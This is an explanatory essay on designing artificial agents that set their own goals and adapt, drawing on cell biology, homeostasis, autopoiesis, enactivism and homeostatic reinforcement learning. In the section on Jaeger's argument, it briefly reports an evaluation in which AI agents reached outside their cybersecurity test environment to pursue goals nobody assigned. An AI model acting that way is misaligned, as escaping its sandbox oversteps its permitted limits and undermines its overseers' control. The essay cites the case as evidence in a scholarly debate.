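# Building artificial agents that choose their own goals and survive change, with the living organism as a model

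## What autonomy and adaptivity mean, and how organisms achieve them

An autonomous agent chooses its goals based on its own needs, and an adaptive agent keeps functioning when its surroundings change. Living organisms do both. Since the 1940s, researchers have used them as the model for machines that might do the same, first in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), later in robotics and artificial life, and now also in work on agents that run on large language models. Much of the vocabulary comes from physiology and is easiest to understand by looking at an organism, even one as simple as a single cell.

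### A cell that changes course

*Stentor roeseli* is a single-celled, trumpet-shaped pond organism just visible to the naked eye. It glues itself to algal debris with mucus and beats its cilia, the fine hairs at its wide end, to create a small whirlpool that carries food to its mouth. Members of the genus eat bacteria, smaller single-celled organisms and detritus, and are eaten by larger animals, according to *Switching of behavioral modes and their modulation by a geometrical cue*. An anchored *Stentor* can feed without moving, but it cannot easily escape a threat.

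In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how the single-celled *Stentor roeseli* responds to continued irritation. It bends away, alters the beat of its cilia, contracts sharply onto its anchor point, and finally lets go and swims off. Other biologists came to disbelieve this, largely because a replication failed in 1967. The researchers could not obtain *S. roeseli* and had used a related species that much prefers swimming to staying still. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, tested *S. roeseli* itself. They placed the cells in a droplet under a microscope and used a fine glass needle to squirt them with plastic beads in water containing a little sodium azide, a poison. When a cell seemed to have settled, they squirted it again.

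Few cells went through the whole list in order, and one contracted twenty times after a single squirt. But all 44 cells that let go had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent their bodies or altered their cilia. Where a cell showed both a mild response and a contraction, the mild one came first in 40 of 44 cases, compared with about 22 expected if there were no preferred order. Cells may try less drastic responses first because letting go means giving up a feeding ground and finding another, but this is the experimenters' guess, and they did not test it.

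Dexter and colleagues also found that the choice between contracting again and detaching looked like a fair coin toss. The share of cells still attached fell by about half with each further contraction, regardless of what had happened before. That estimate uses only the 44 cells that detached and leaves out those that contracted and stayed, so the true chance of detaching after any one contraction is probably lower than half.

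It is unclear how the cell does any of this without a nervous system. Its membrane contains channels that respond to touch and produce electrical pulses much like a neuron's, so the membrane and the protein skeleton beneath it are the most likely places to find the mechanism. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, a 2023 review, treats the mechanism behind such sequences as an open problem.

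### Defining the two properties

The definitions at the top of this section come from *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023), which proposes giving artificial agents an internal environment to look after. The paper defines autonomy as choosing goals based on needs, and adaptivity as surviving in environments that keep changing. It cites the *Stentor* experiments as evidence that even a single cell adjusts its goals to its needs. This reads too much into the experiments, which varied the irritation but never the cell's hunger. They show a cell changing its behaviour under persistent irritation, which is closer to adaptivity.

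Fruit flies, which Lee and colleagues also discuss, are a better example of goals that follow needs, because a change inside the fly changes what it goes after. In a starved fly, one signalling molecule raises sensitivity to food odours while another weakens the response to unpleasant ones. Starved flies tend to stay and exploit a patch of food, whereas well-fed flies wander and explore.

Engineers often use "autonomy" in a weaker sense. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, a survey of how researchers use the word, quote the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer's requirement that an agent function "without human intervention, supervision, or instruction". They object that many machines and all organisms meet this requirement almost trivially. A more serious problem is that it doesn't specify where the agent's goals come from. A robot vacuum cleaner can work alone all afternoon on a goal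 its manufacturer set, while a child under constant supervision in a classroom still has goals of their own. The word "autonomy" is therefore best reserved for choosing one's own goals.

Adaptivity also needs a more precise definition than survival, because a thing can survive through luck or, like a rock, through hardness. In *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a lecture on the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, Di Paolo (2006) counts behaviour as adaptive if it helps keep the organism's essential variables (internal quantities such as body temperature) within the limits it needs to live. This definition excludes the rock, which does nothing, and lets an observer judge a single action by its effect on a measurable quantity, without waiting to see whether the animal dies. Adaptivity in this sense is a system's capacity to regulate itself and its interactions with the environment so that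 it persists when conditions change.

### Each property without the other

A thermostat on a water bath turns on the heating when the water cools. If an experimenter turns the dial, the temperature follows the new setting, which *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes as functioning "as if it were a goal". But the experimenter chose the setting, and the thermostat does not need the water to be warm, since nothing happens to it if the water goes cold. A laptop that slows its processor when it overheats is a little closer to an organism, because it controls a temperature that its own operation depends on. It is modestly adaptive, but its user still picks every task.

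Some theorists would not call either device adaptive. In *Adaptivity*, Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) use the word only for systems that define their own goals and compensate for changes that threaten their continued identity. By this definition, a system must be autonomous to be adaptive. A looser definition that doesn't require autonomy has a practical advantage, since an engineer can measure how well a machine regulates itself before anyone has settled whose goals it has.

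Conversely, an agent can have needs but lack adaptivity. Suppose a robot explores while its battery is full and heads for its charger when the battery runs low, so that its goals depend on its need for power. If it has learned only one route and the charger is moved to the next room, it will still have the right goal, but it will drive to the old spot and run out of power there.

The body's responses can also fail outside the conditions in which they evolved. Ashby points out that sweating cools an animal only if the air is not saturated with moisture. Faster breathing clears carbon dioxide from the blood only if the air contains less than about 5 per cent carbon dioxide.

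Organisms differ greatly in how far they can adapt beyond such inborn responses. A kitten that has never met a fire may sniff at it or walk straight on to it. In Ashby's example, an experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves closer when the fire burns low. Flatworms can adapt to conditions that their ancestors probably never met. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes experiments in which barium, which blocks a type of channel that cells depend on, destroyed the worms' heads. The worms then grew new heads that worked in barium, and this adaptation involved only a handful of their tens of thousands of genes. No existing machine repairs itself in this way.

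### Staying within limits

Homeostasis means keeping an organism's internal conditions within the range it needs to survive. *Design for a Brain* gives the example of blood glucose. The tissues starve if the concentration falls below about 0.06 per cent, and other harm follows if it rises above about 0.18 per cent. When the level drops below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stored glycogen into glucose. Appetite also rises, so the animal eats. When the level climbs too high, the pancreas releases more insulin and the liver removes glucose from the blood. Muscles and skin take up some too, and the kidneys excrete the excess. In each case the deviation triggers a process that opposes it, which engineers call negative feedback.

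Ashby proposed identifying essential variables without any prior knowledge of physiology, by disturbing one variable at a time and observing the effects. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has little further effect, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he soon dies. A large change in one essential variable also changes the others. If a rat's pulse stops, its breathing stops soon after and its temperature falls to that of the room.

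All of this fits into a short formula. Call the essential variables x₁ to xₙ, and give each xᵢ a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The agent survives as long as

lᵢ ≤ xᵢ(t) ≤ uᵢ for every variable i and every time t.

The viability zone is the set of internal states that satisfy all these conditions at once. The setpoint, which is the preferred value of each variable, lies inside this zone. For human body temperature it is about 36.5°C, so a runner at 38.5°C is above the setpoint but still inside the zone. The formula simplifies by giving each variable fixed limits, whereas in a real body the tolerable range of one variable often depends on the others (a cold animal needs more fuel).

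Di Paolo asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal, and in what sense it was essential if the animal lives. The glucose figures suggest part of an answer. The body starts to correct at 0.07 per cent and the tissues starve below 0.06, so regulation happens between a limit that triggers action and a limit where damage begins. Damage also takes time, so an animal can go out of bounds for a while and come back. A designer who copies Ashby's scheme has to set both limits, because an agent that waits until the fatal limit will react too late.

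An agent usually has to sense an internal variable to act on it. Interoception is the sensing of one's own internal state, such as glucose, oxygen or blood pressure. Hunger, an everyday example, also links homeostasis to the choice of goals. An animal that is exploring when its glucose drops will stop and look for food. Lee and colleagues stress that the animal does not have to unlearn anything to make the switch. The internal signal changes which of its existing abilities the animal uses.

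### Systems that make themselves

Besides keeping its body's variables steady (homeostasis), an organism produces that body. In a living cell, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane pumps substances in and out, which keeps the concentrations inside at levels where the reactions can continue. Barandiaran and Moreno use this loop as their basic example. This self-production is called autopoiesis, after the Greek for the same idea, and is defined as a system's continuous production of the parts and boundary that make it up. The usual contrast is a car factory, which produces cars rather than itself.

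A system of this kind is precarious, meaning that it would fall apart if its own activity stopped. A crystal stays a crystal without doing anything, but a body has to keep taking in matter and energy. The lungs, for example, supply oxygen that the rest of the organism needs, including the muscles that work the lungs. If breathing stops for some minutes, the organism dies and cannot be restarted, whereas a robot can be switched off for a month and still start again.

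*Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims, 2022) builds on this difference. Because an organism's material keeps wearing out, it always needs something from its surroundings, so things outside it are good or bad for it. Sims defines self-concern as a system's tendency to bring about states in which it can go on maintaining itself, and says the term does not refer to feeling or self-awareness. The definition covers a bacterium but not an image classifier that recognises dangerous dogs 99 per cent of the time and does nothing when one attacks it.

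These ideas developed over about a century. In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Claude Bernard held that a free and independent life depends on a stable internal environment. The American physiologist Walter Cannon worked out the mechanisms that keep it stable and named the process homeostasis. Ashby then described survival as keeping certain variables within limits, a description that could fit any machine, and he built the homeostat to demonstrate it. In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela focused on the organisation of the living system rather than on its variables. They described an autopoietic system as a special kind of homeostatic system that keeps its own organisation constant while material passes through it.

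### Reinforcement learning

Most present attempts to build such agents borrow their mathematics from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r, which is a single number. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. Learning means improving the policy so as to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of

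r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ usually lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about 35 per cent as much. A small γ gives an agent that grabs what is near, and a γ close to 1 gives one that will put up with a long dull stretch for the sake of a large reward at the end.

Standard reinforcement learning falls short of an organism in both autonomy and adaptivity. The designer supplies the reward function, so the agent chooses its actions but not its goals. The theory also assumes that the rewards and the workings of the environment stay the same over time, which, as Lee and colleagues point out, they seldom do for an animal. Lee and colleagues want to narrow both gaps by splitting the state into an internal and an external part and letting the reward depend on the internal one.

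### Three ways to use an organism as a model

Engineers can copy mechanisms from living organisms. For example, robot builders have programmed artificial hormones that raise or lower a robot's sensitivity to its surroundings, so that where energy is plentiful, the robot tolerates a larger energy deficit before it looks for more. Copying is attractive because the mechanism already works in animals, but engineers may also copy details that mattered only because the original was made of cells.

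Copying a function is less literal. The engineer reproduces what a process achieves, such as holding an internal variable near a setpoint, by any convenient means. Lee and colleagues call their approach functionalist, and Sims likewise asks for processes in machines that are functionally similar to those of life. This option is the most flexible and the easiest to implement, because an essential variable can be a number in a program. It is also the option that most easily leaves out what makes the process matter to an organism. If the number reaches zero, nothing falls apart unless the programmer has written a line that ends the run, so the machine has homeostasis without precariousness.

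The most demanding approach is to copy the organism's self-producing organisation, or autopoiesis. Froese and colleagues describe two research programmes that attempt this. One simulates autopoiesis on computers and goes back to a model that Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published in 1974. The other has tried since the early 1990s to create simple chemical models of cellular life in the laboratory. Critics of the simulations argue that a program cannot be autopoietic even in principle. The chemical work avoids that objection but faces the practical difficulties of chemistry.

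Froese and colleagues call a system constitutively autonomous if it produces and maintains its own identity, and behaviourally autonomous if it can interact with its environment in a stable or flexible way, regardless of who made it. Robots can be behaviourally autonomous, but none was constitutively autonomous when Froese and colleagues wrote, because a robot's existence as a unit did not depend on what it did. Varela thought there could be no halfway stage, while Froese and colleagues consider a scale that runs from negative feedback through homeostasis to autopoiesis. Whether a machine at the lower end of that scale can have its own goals is disputed.

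## Deciding when a goal is the agent's own

Anyone trying to build a machine with its own goals needs a way to tell whether they have succeeded, and biology does not offer a ready-made test. In the late 1950s, the biologist David Rogers filmed a neutrophil, a kind of human immune cell, crawling among red blood cells after a zigzagging bacterium, which it eventually caught and ate. The neutrophil appears to be hunting, but the John Templeton Foundation (2023), a research funder whose report on biological agency opens with this film, notes that there is no widely accepted theory of what agency is or how it arises.

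Computer scientists define "agent" loosely. A standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counts as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat.

### Four grades

One way to judge whether a goal is an agent's own is to ask why the agent pursues it, then keep asking why of each answer until there are no more answers. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the chain of answers is short and ends with the person who switched it on. For other agents, the chain is longer or ends somewhere else.

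| Grade | What the agent settles for itself | Where the answers run out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Given goal | At most, how to move | An instruction from a user or maker | A robot vacuum cleaner |
| 2. Chosen subgoals | The steps towards a goal that someone else set | The same kind of instruction, several steps back | A language-model agent that has orders to repair a program and decides to write a test first |
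| 3. Designed needs | Which goal to pursue now, depending on its internal state | Variables and limits that a designer fixed | A robot that breaks off exploring to recharge |
| 4. Self-produced norms | What counts as good or bad for it | The agent would otherwise cease to exist | A bacterium swimming towards sugar |

The grades rank agents by where their goals come from, not by skill. A language-model agent that can do a day's programming is at grade 2, below a bacterium. If "its own needs" is read loosely, autonomy starts at grade 3, because the agent's internal state determines what it pursues. On a strict reading it starts at grade 4, because a need that someone wrote into a program belongs to that person. Most of the dispute is about whether the difference between grades 3 and 4 matters, and whether a machine could ever reach grade 4.

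### Three conditions for agency

The most carefully worked-out criterion comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*. They complain that most definitions of agency use words such as "action" and "goal", which themselves need defining. The definitions share the idea of "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in a particular environment. From this idea they draw three conditions.

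Individuality means that a system marks itself off from its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Similarly, a robot's frame holds its parts together, but the designer decides what the whole is for. A definition of agency cannot rely on such an observer, because the observer is also an agent, whom another observer would have to pick out, and so on. A cell avoids this regress because it produces the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

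Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what passes between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues found this hard to pin down. Energy will not do as the measure, because a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work and still steers. Statistical influence will not do either, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move alike for almost the whole way down. They settle for something weaker than causation. Write S for the state of the agent, E for the state of the environment, and Q for the conditions that shape how the two affect each other. Then

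dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since the change in each depends on both. The equation for p breaks this symmetry because, for some period T, the agent's own state alters some of the conditions, which the environment does not normally do. An agent needs to do this only some of the time. The diver uses leg muscles to jump from solid ground into free fall, and gravity determines the motion after that.

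Normativity means that the system can succeed or fail by its own standard. A planet lacks normativity because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. Barandiaran (2025) writes in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that in agents, norms take the place of laws, and goals take the place of equilibria.

Each condition rules out some cases. Gas in a container has no identity except the one the walls impose. A cell undergoing passive osmosis is an individual and may benefit from the osmosis, but it does not drive the process. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease starts in that person's body but does not follow any norm of theirs. A kitten whose mother warms it gets what it needs, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims up a food gradient under the control of its own metabolism meets all three conditions.

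Barandiaran and colleagues then describe a type of organisation that would produce all of this. An agent is a network of processes in which every process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and each would run down if cut off from the rest. The network needs certain things from its environment, and it adjusts how it interacts with that environment in ways that help keep some of its processes going. The definition doesn't mention chemistry, so the processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits, and life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, builds on this to ask whether groups, and systems made of people and machines together, can be autonomous agents.

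According to a footnote in *Defining Agency*, an agent's regulation must not come from a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the whole agent, because such a subsystem acts like an outside constraint. This should worry builders, because a reward function that a programmer wrote once and that nothing in the agent can alter fits that description.

### Two design principles and a hungry robot

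Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, turn similar ideas into instructions for builders. They are enactivists, who hold that living things give their surroundings a meaning by keeping themselves going (sugar is food only because something needs it). They propose two design principles:

- The system must be able to generate its own identity as a system, at some level of description.
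- The system must be able to regulate its interaction with the environment in relation to a viability constraint, meaning a limit it has to respect in order to stay viable.

Froese and Ziemke call the identity principle the "hard problem" of enactive AI because it rules out both of the usual ways to make such a robot. A designer who specifies the machine part by part imposes an identity on it, and so does one who uses an evolutionary algorithm to pick the best of many candidates, since somebody must first specify what a candidate is. The remaining option is to design surroundings in which an agent puts itself together. If anyone manages this, Froese and Ziemke expect the agent to have a practical advantage over an ordinary homeostatic machine, which protects its temperature or charge but not the mechanism that does the protecting. An agent that maintains its whole organisation would protect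 that mechanism too.

Any engineer can implement the regulation principle if allowed to supply the viability constraint. The result is a grade 3 machine. Froese and Ziemke consider such machines useful for studying adaptivity, but do not think anything matters to the machines.

They support this with the example of a robot described by the researcher Domenico Parisi, whose controller has two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke accept that these inputs affect what the robot does, but deny that it drinks because it wants to stop being thirsty. In their view, the "hunger" input is one more number that complicates the calculation between sensors and motors. It doesn't create anyone for whom going hungry is bad, and its label means something only to the designer. They take this reasoning from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued against early AI that nobody can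 make bare facts relevant to a machine by adding more facts about which ones are relevant. They think adding an input fails for the same reason. The objection would apply equally to a language-model agent whose prompt includes a line stating that its energy is low.

As stated, the argument would also apply to organisms, since a nerve cell that signals low glucose delivers only pulses too. The difference between an organism and an artificial agent must lie in what happens if the signal has no effect. Here Froese and Ziemke appeal to precariousness. The philosopher Hans Jonas had used this idea to distinguish organisms from a target-seeking torpedo, because only the organism has something to lose. Froese and Ziemke call the organism's way of existing "being by doing".

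They make a related point with a robot that Bourgine and Stewart imagined, which roams a table top and must neither stop nor fall off. Bourgine and Stewart counted it as cognitive because it satisfies this viability constraint. But if the experimenter adds a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table, crossing the middle counts as failure, even though nothing about the robot has changed.

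Some constraints in the example depend more on the experimenter's decision than others, because crossing a line does not harm the robot, while a fall may break it. As a rough test, builders could remove a rule and see whether anything bad still happens to the machine.

Froese and Ziemke admit that logic alone does not prove their claim that precarious existence gives rise to meaning. They ask readers to judge it by how coherent the resulting theory is.

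### Jaeger's argument that algorithms only mimic agency

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, denies that any algorithm within the present framework of AI can be an agent. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A true agent can set its own goals.
2. Organisms can do this because they manufacture themselves, which gives them the basic goal of staying alive.
3. An algorithm does not manufacture itself, and its goals always come from outside.
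4. In a cell, "software" and "hardware" produce each other. In a computer, engineers keep them apart, so an algorithm reaches the world only through interfaces that someone else supplies.
5. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading. An algorithm lives in a "small world", where every problem comes already defined.
6. Algorithms therefore imitate agency, and no increase in size will change that, because agency depends on how a system is organised.

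Jaeger was writing about the chatbots of early 2023. The language-model agents of 2026 use tools, keep memories and can work for many hours without help, so the premises need checking again.

The claim about self-manufacture holds up. No language-model agent produces the chips it runs on, and its weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) do not decay when it stops working. As Jaeger notes, one can store, erase and reload an algorithm indefinitely without affecting its performance. An agent may copy its own files or rewrite the code around it, but it does not constantly replace parts that wear out. Robots that feed themselves come somewhat closer, as does OpenLife, where language-model agents must earn their budget and can exhaust it. Jaeger concedes that programs can emulate self-production, and that researchers have long known how to do this in simple grid-based simulations,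 but doubts that an emulation could capture everything a living system can do.

The claim that an algorithm's goals always come from outside is harder to defend. Jaeger wrote that even the smartest language model would never set its own goals, because its makers program it for a specific task, however abstract. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had reached outside their test environment to pursue ends that nobody had assigned them. Jaeger could reply that these ends were subgoals of doing well in the evaluation, which would put the agents at grade 2, or that training had instilled them. Either reply may be right. But if a goal comes from outside whenever it has a cause in the agent's past, then the goals of animals come from outside too.

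Whether anybody assigned a goal is a separate question from whether the agent pursues it because of a need. A hungry fly looks for food because of a need, and nobody assigned it that goal. Someone who stacks shelves for a wage also acts because of a need, but the goal is assigned. The vacuum cleaner has an assigned goal and no needs. The agents in METR's report had unassigned goals but no needs, since they had no internal quantity that they had to keep within limits to go on existing. Such goals can be surprising and even dangerous, but showing that an agent did something nobody asked for is not enough to establish that it is autonomous.

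Software and hardware are still separate, in that engineers can move a model from one set of chips to another. Jaeger inferred from this separation that AI would stay confined to the symbolic realm and affect the world only through people. That inference has failed, because language-model agents run commands and alter other people's computers with no person in between. Jaeger also thought it extremely unlikely that autonomous AI would operate freely outside its computing environment. METR's report does not strictly refute this prediction, which was about artificial general intelligence with aims of its own, but the prediction is now less reassuring.

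The claim about small worlds has held up worst. Jaeger lists seven ingredients of general intelligence and grants algorithms only three: reasoning, problem solving and learning. The other four are common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity, and creating new representations of what one knows. Yet current agents routinely take a vaguely worded request, work out which documents bear on it, and try another approach when their first reading of the problem turns out to be wrong. If one replies that they only manipulate symbols whose relevance comes from human writing, the claim is no longer about what algorithms can do, and no performance could count against it. Jaeger's own example of an organism in a large world is a bacterium, which uses evolved mechanisms to tell nutrients from toxins. But it can respond only to chemicals that its receptors detect, so its world seems fairly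 small.

What survives of the argument is the link between producing oneself and having something at stake. Critics have attacked this link from several directions.

### Replies

Ashby defined survival as keeping essential variables within limits, and Lee and colleagues likewise treat it as a function that a program can have. On this view, a robot that keeps its charge between two limits survives in the same sense as a rat that keeps up its blood glucose. This is an argument against the claim that agents must consist of proteins, but Barandiaran and colleagues do not hold that view, and Froese and Ziemke leave the question open. Both groups disagree with Ashby about who sets the limits. An engineer can lower the robot's limit from 20 per cent to 5 by changing a number in its program, but nobody can reset the rat's glucose limit that way. Still, the robot stops at zero charge whatever its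 program contains, so its need for power is less arbitrary than most of the numbers a designer might call a need, even if the formula for a drive treats them all alike.

Another reply is that no organism chose its needs either. Natural selection gave bacteria their response to sugar much as a designer gives a robot a low-battery threshold, so if an outside origin disqualifies the robot's goals, it should disqualify the bacterium's. Enactivists can answer that the test is what keeps a norm in force now, not where it came from. A bacterium with no evolutionary history would still die without food, whereas a programmer can remove the robot's threshold by changing a line of code. Jaeger accepts that evolution shapes what organisms do. Froese and Ziemke, quoting the philosopher Evan Thompson, add that natural selection cannot explain what makes organisms individuals, because it presupposes organised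 individuals that reproduce.

This is a good answer, but enactivists who give it can no longer dismiss a machine's goals merely because a person put them there. If a machine came to depend on its own activity for its existence, its human origin would be no reason to deny that its goals were its own.

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, argue from the opposite side. They accept that organisms maintain themselves but deny that purposes follow from it. They draw on Humberto Maturana, who helped to invent the concept of autopoiesis but thought that living things have no more purpose than anything else in nature. An organism's sensing and movements affect each other in a closed loop, and enactivists see in this loop a self that is directed at a world. Villalobos and Ward object that a purpose is directed at something, whereas a loop has no beginning and is directed at nothing unless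 an observer picks a starting point. Enactivists add that organisms respond selectively, to sugar and not to everything else around them. But a candle flame is selective too, since it depends on oxygen and is unaffected by argon, and nobody thinks that it values oxygen. If neither a closed loop nor a selective response yields purposes, enactivists need to explain why the two together should.

Villalobos and Ward do not claim to have shown that Maturana was right, and they allow that another argument might justify talk of purposes. They also set aside Di Paolo's notion of adaptivity, which gives their opponents their best reply. A flame does not detect that its oxygen is running low and go to find more, whereas a bacterium does something like this with food. But a thermostat also detects and corrects deviations, and it has no purposes. Each property on the enactivists' list can be found in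 something without goals. The enactivists' claim that the combination produces goals rests on Jonas's idea that whatever can perish has something at stake.

Some organisms also act against their own maintenance, which is hard to explain if staying alive is their basic goal. Jaeger says in a footnote that most self-sacrifice makes biological sense because the animal's death benefits its offspring or other relatives, with human suicide a tragic exception. But if the relatives benefit, the norm behind the sacrifice no longer comes from the self-production of the individual that dies.

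Smoking is a more everyday problem. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, give it as an example of a habit that sustains itself and may harm the organism. It would be odd to say that the wish for a cigarette is not the smoker's own, and they avoid this by treating the habit itself as a self-sustaining network that can have its own norms. Regular performance of the habit stabilizes the nerves, muscles and surroundings that make it possible, so the habit dies out if the person stops. They call this sensorimotor autonomy. It is attractive to builders because it requires no metabolism, and a robot would only have to acquire habits that keep themselves going. It also makes grade 4 much easier to reach, because anyone who accepts a craving as a self-produced norm needs a reason to exclude other self-reinforcing patterns, including any that form in a machine.

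### The free energy principle as a source of norms

Kiverstein and colleagues look to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle for a mathematical description of sensorimotor autonomy. According to this principle, an organism persists by staying in states that are probable for its kind, as fish usually stay in water. The surprise of a sensory state s is −ln p(s), which is large when the state is improbable. An organism cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can calculate free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise, so keeping free energy low keeps surprise low. Eating when hungry, for example, keeps blood glucose in its probable range.

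One difficulty is that the mathematics fits almost anything. Two pendulums that hang from the same beam can fall into step, and a physicist can describe each as minimising free energy by inferring the motion of the other. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere active inference". They distinguish it from "adaptive active inference", in which a system chooses between sequences of actions according to the free energy it expects from each. In its usual form,

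expected free energy = −(instrumental value) − (epistemic value).

Instrumental value is high when the agent expects to sense what it prefers, and epistemic value is high when it expects to learn something. An agent that minimises the total will sometimes explore, even though exploring raises its uncertainty for a while.

Kiverstein and colleagues' main example is a simulated bacterium that Tschantz and colleagues built in 2020. It could run straight ahead or tumble into a new direction. It tumbled when it estimated that running offered less, learned what tumbling did, and went back to running once there was little more to learn. This moved it at least some way towards food. Kiverstein and colleagues conclude that the imperative to minimise expected free energy could serve as an intrinsic norm for an artificial agent.

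Other theorists doubt that the mathematics suits agents at all. Aguilera and colleagues argue that it applies only to systems whose interaction with the environment is symmetrical, which would contradict the asymmetry condition. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argue that a system which keeps returning to the same set of states keeps no trace of its history, whereas organisms change permanently as they develop and learn. Kiverstein and colleagues answer both objections by treating the equations as idealisations that a real system can violate temporarily but follow on average. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built the models that would confirm this.

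A simpler objection also remains unanswered: a model of autonomy may not itself be autonomous, just as a model of intelligence may not be intelligent. The simulated bacterium has no body, exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings, and would not fall apart if it swam the wrong way. Froese and Taguchi had argued in 2019 that simulated agents can only act as if they had norms of their own, and Froese is one of the paper's three authors. On the four-grade scale, the simulated bacterium belongs at grade 3, because its programmers gave it the preference for food and minimising expected free energy only determined how it got food.

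## Giving the agent needs and turning them into rewards

A robot that stops exploring to recharge has goals that follow from its needs. Its designer supplied those needs, however, so enactivists would not call them the robot's own. Lee and colleagues describe three steps for building such an agent. The designer separates the agent's internal state from the external state, lets the two affect each other only through a boundary, and derives the reward from the internal state. These steps require no new learning algorithm because they change only what a reinforcement learner observes and the reward it receives.

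### Separating inside from outside

In ordinary reinforcement learning, one state s describes everything, and one set of probabilities governs how it changes. Lee and colleagues split s into an internal part and an external part, each with its own rules. Body temperature, for example, stays nearly constant all year while the weather changes. The body still has to sweat, shiver or move into the shade to keep its temperature steady, because separate rules alone don't do this.

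The outside may affect the inside only through a boundary, as air temperature affects the body through the skin. Write I for the internal state, E for the external state and B for the boundary. Then

p(I, E | B) = p(I | B) · p(E | B).

Once we know the state of the boundary, we can learn nothing more about the inside from facts about the outside. Statisticians call a boundary with this property a Markov blanket. A robot's charging contacts can play this role. If they carry current, the battery charges the same way whether the charger is in the kitchen or the hall.

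The agent should have less to relearn when the world changes. If someone moves the charger, the robot has to find it again, but a low battery means the same as before. Lee and colleagues present this as a proposal and report no experiment that measures how much relearning it avoids.

Designers also have some freedom over where to draw the boundary between an agent and its environment. In their review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) warn that this boundary is often hard to draw. A built-in battery is clearly inside the robot, but a battery pack that the robot swaps for a fresh one looks more like food.

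### A robot with two needs

Suppose a small wheeled robot has two internal variables, its battery charge c and its motor temperature T. A simple model of how they change from one time step to the next is

c(t+1) = c(t) − a − b·u(t) + k·z(t)

T(t+1) = T(t) + e·u(t)² − f·(T(t) − T_case(t)).

Here u is how hard the motor works, and z is 1 when the contacts touch a live charger and 0 otherwise. T_case is the temperature of the casing, and the builder measures the constants a, b, k, e and f. The contacts and the casing form the boundary. The layout of the rooms is part of the external state and does not appear in the equations.

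A variable belongs on the list of needs if the robot would stop or break when that variable went out of range, and if the robot can both sense and affect it. A robot that cannot change its own tyres should not have a need for fresh ones, even though tyre wear would eventually stop it, because the need would only add an error that the robot could never correct.

The hardware determines the fatal limits, while the setpoints are partly a matter of judgement. Reasonable values might be:

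| | Battery charge | Motor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 60 per cent | 40°C |
| Fatal limit | 10 per cent | 90°C |
| One unit of deviation | 5 percentage points | 5°C |
| Deviation at the fatal limit | 10 units | 10 units |

The robot's motor can no longer turn the wheels when the battery charge is below 10 per cent. A charge setpoint of 60 per cent leaves room for disturbances in both directions and avoids keeping the battery full all the time, which would make it age faster. A cold motor does no harm, so the robot counts only temperatures above 40°C as deviations.

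Battery charge in percent and motor temperature in degrees need a common scale before their deviations can be added. The builder can divide the distance from each setpoint to its fatal limit into ten units, so that a deviation of 5 is halfway to failure for either variable. If the builder counted temperature in single degrees instead, a slightly warm motor would add more to the total than a nearly flat battery.

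The limit that triggers action must allow for the trip back to the charger. If the longest trip uses 15 percentage points of charge, the robot must turn back before its battery reaches 25 per cent. Some designers write such thresholds into the program. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* surveys work in which a drive below its activation level produces no motivation. Above that level, the motivation equals the drive plus a term for external circumstances. A robot can learn from its needs when to turn back, but a fixed threshold protects it while it learns.

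### From deviation to drive to reward

The robot now has two deviations, and reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximise. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, supply one in two stages. They first combine the deviations into a drive:

D(H) = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

H is the internal state, hᵢ is the current value of variable i, and hᵢ* is its setpoint. To compute the drive, raise each deviation to the power n, add the results and take the m-th root. If an action's outcome changes the internal state by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

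r = D(H) − D(H + K).

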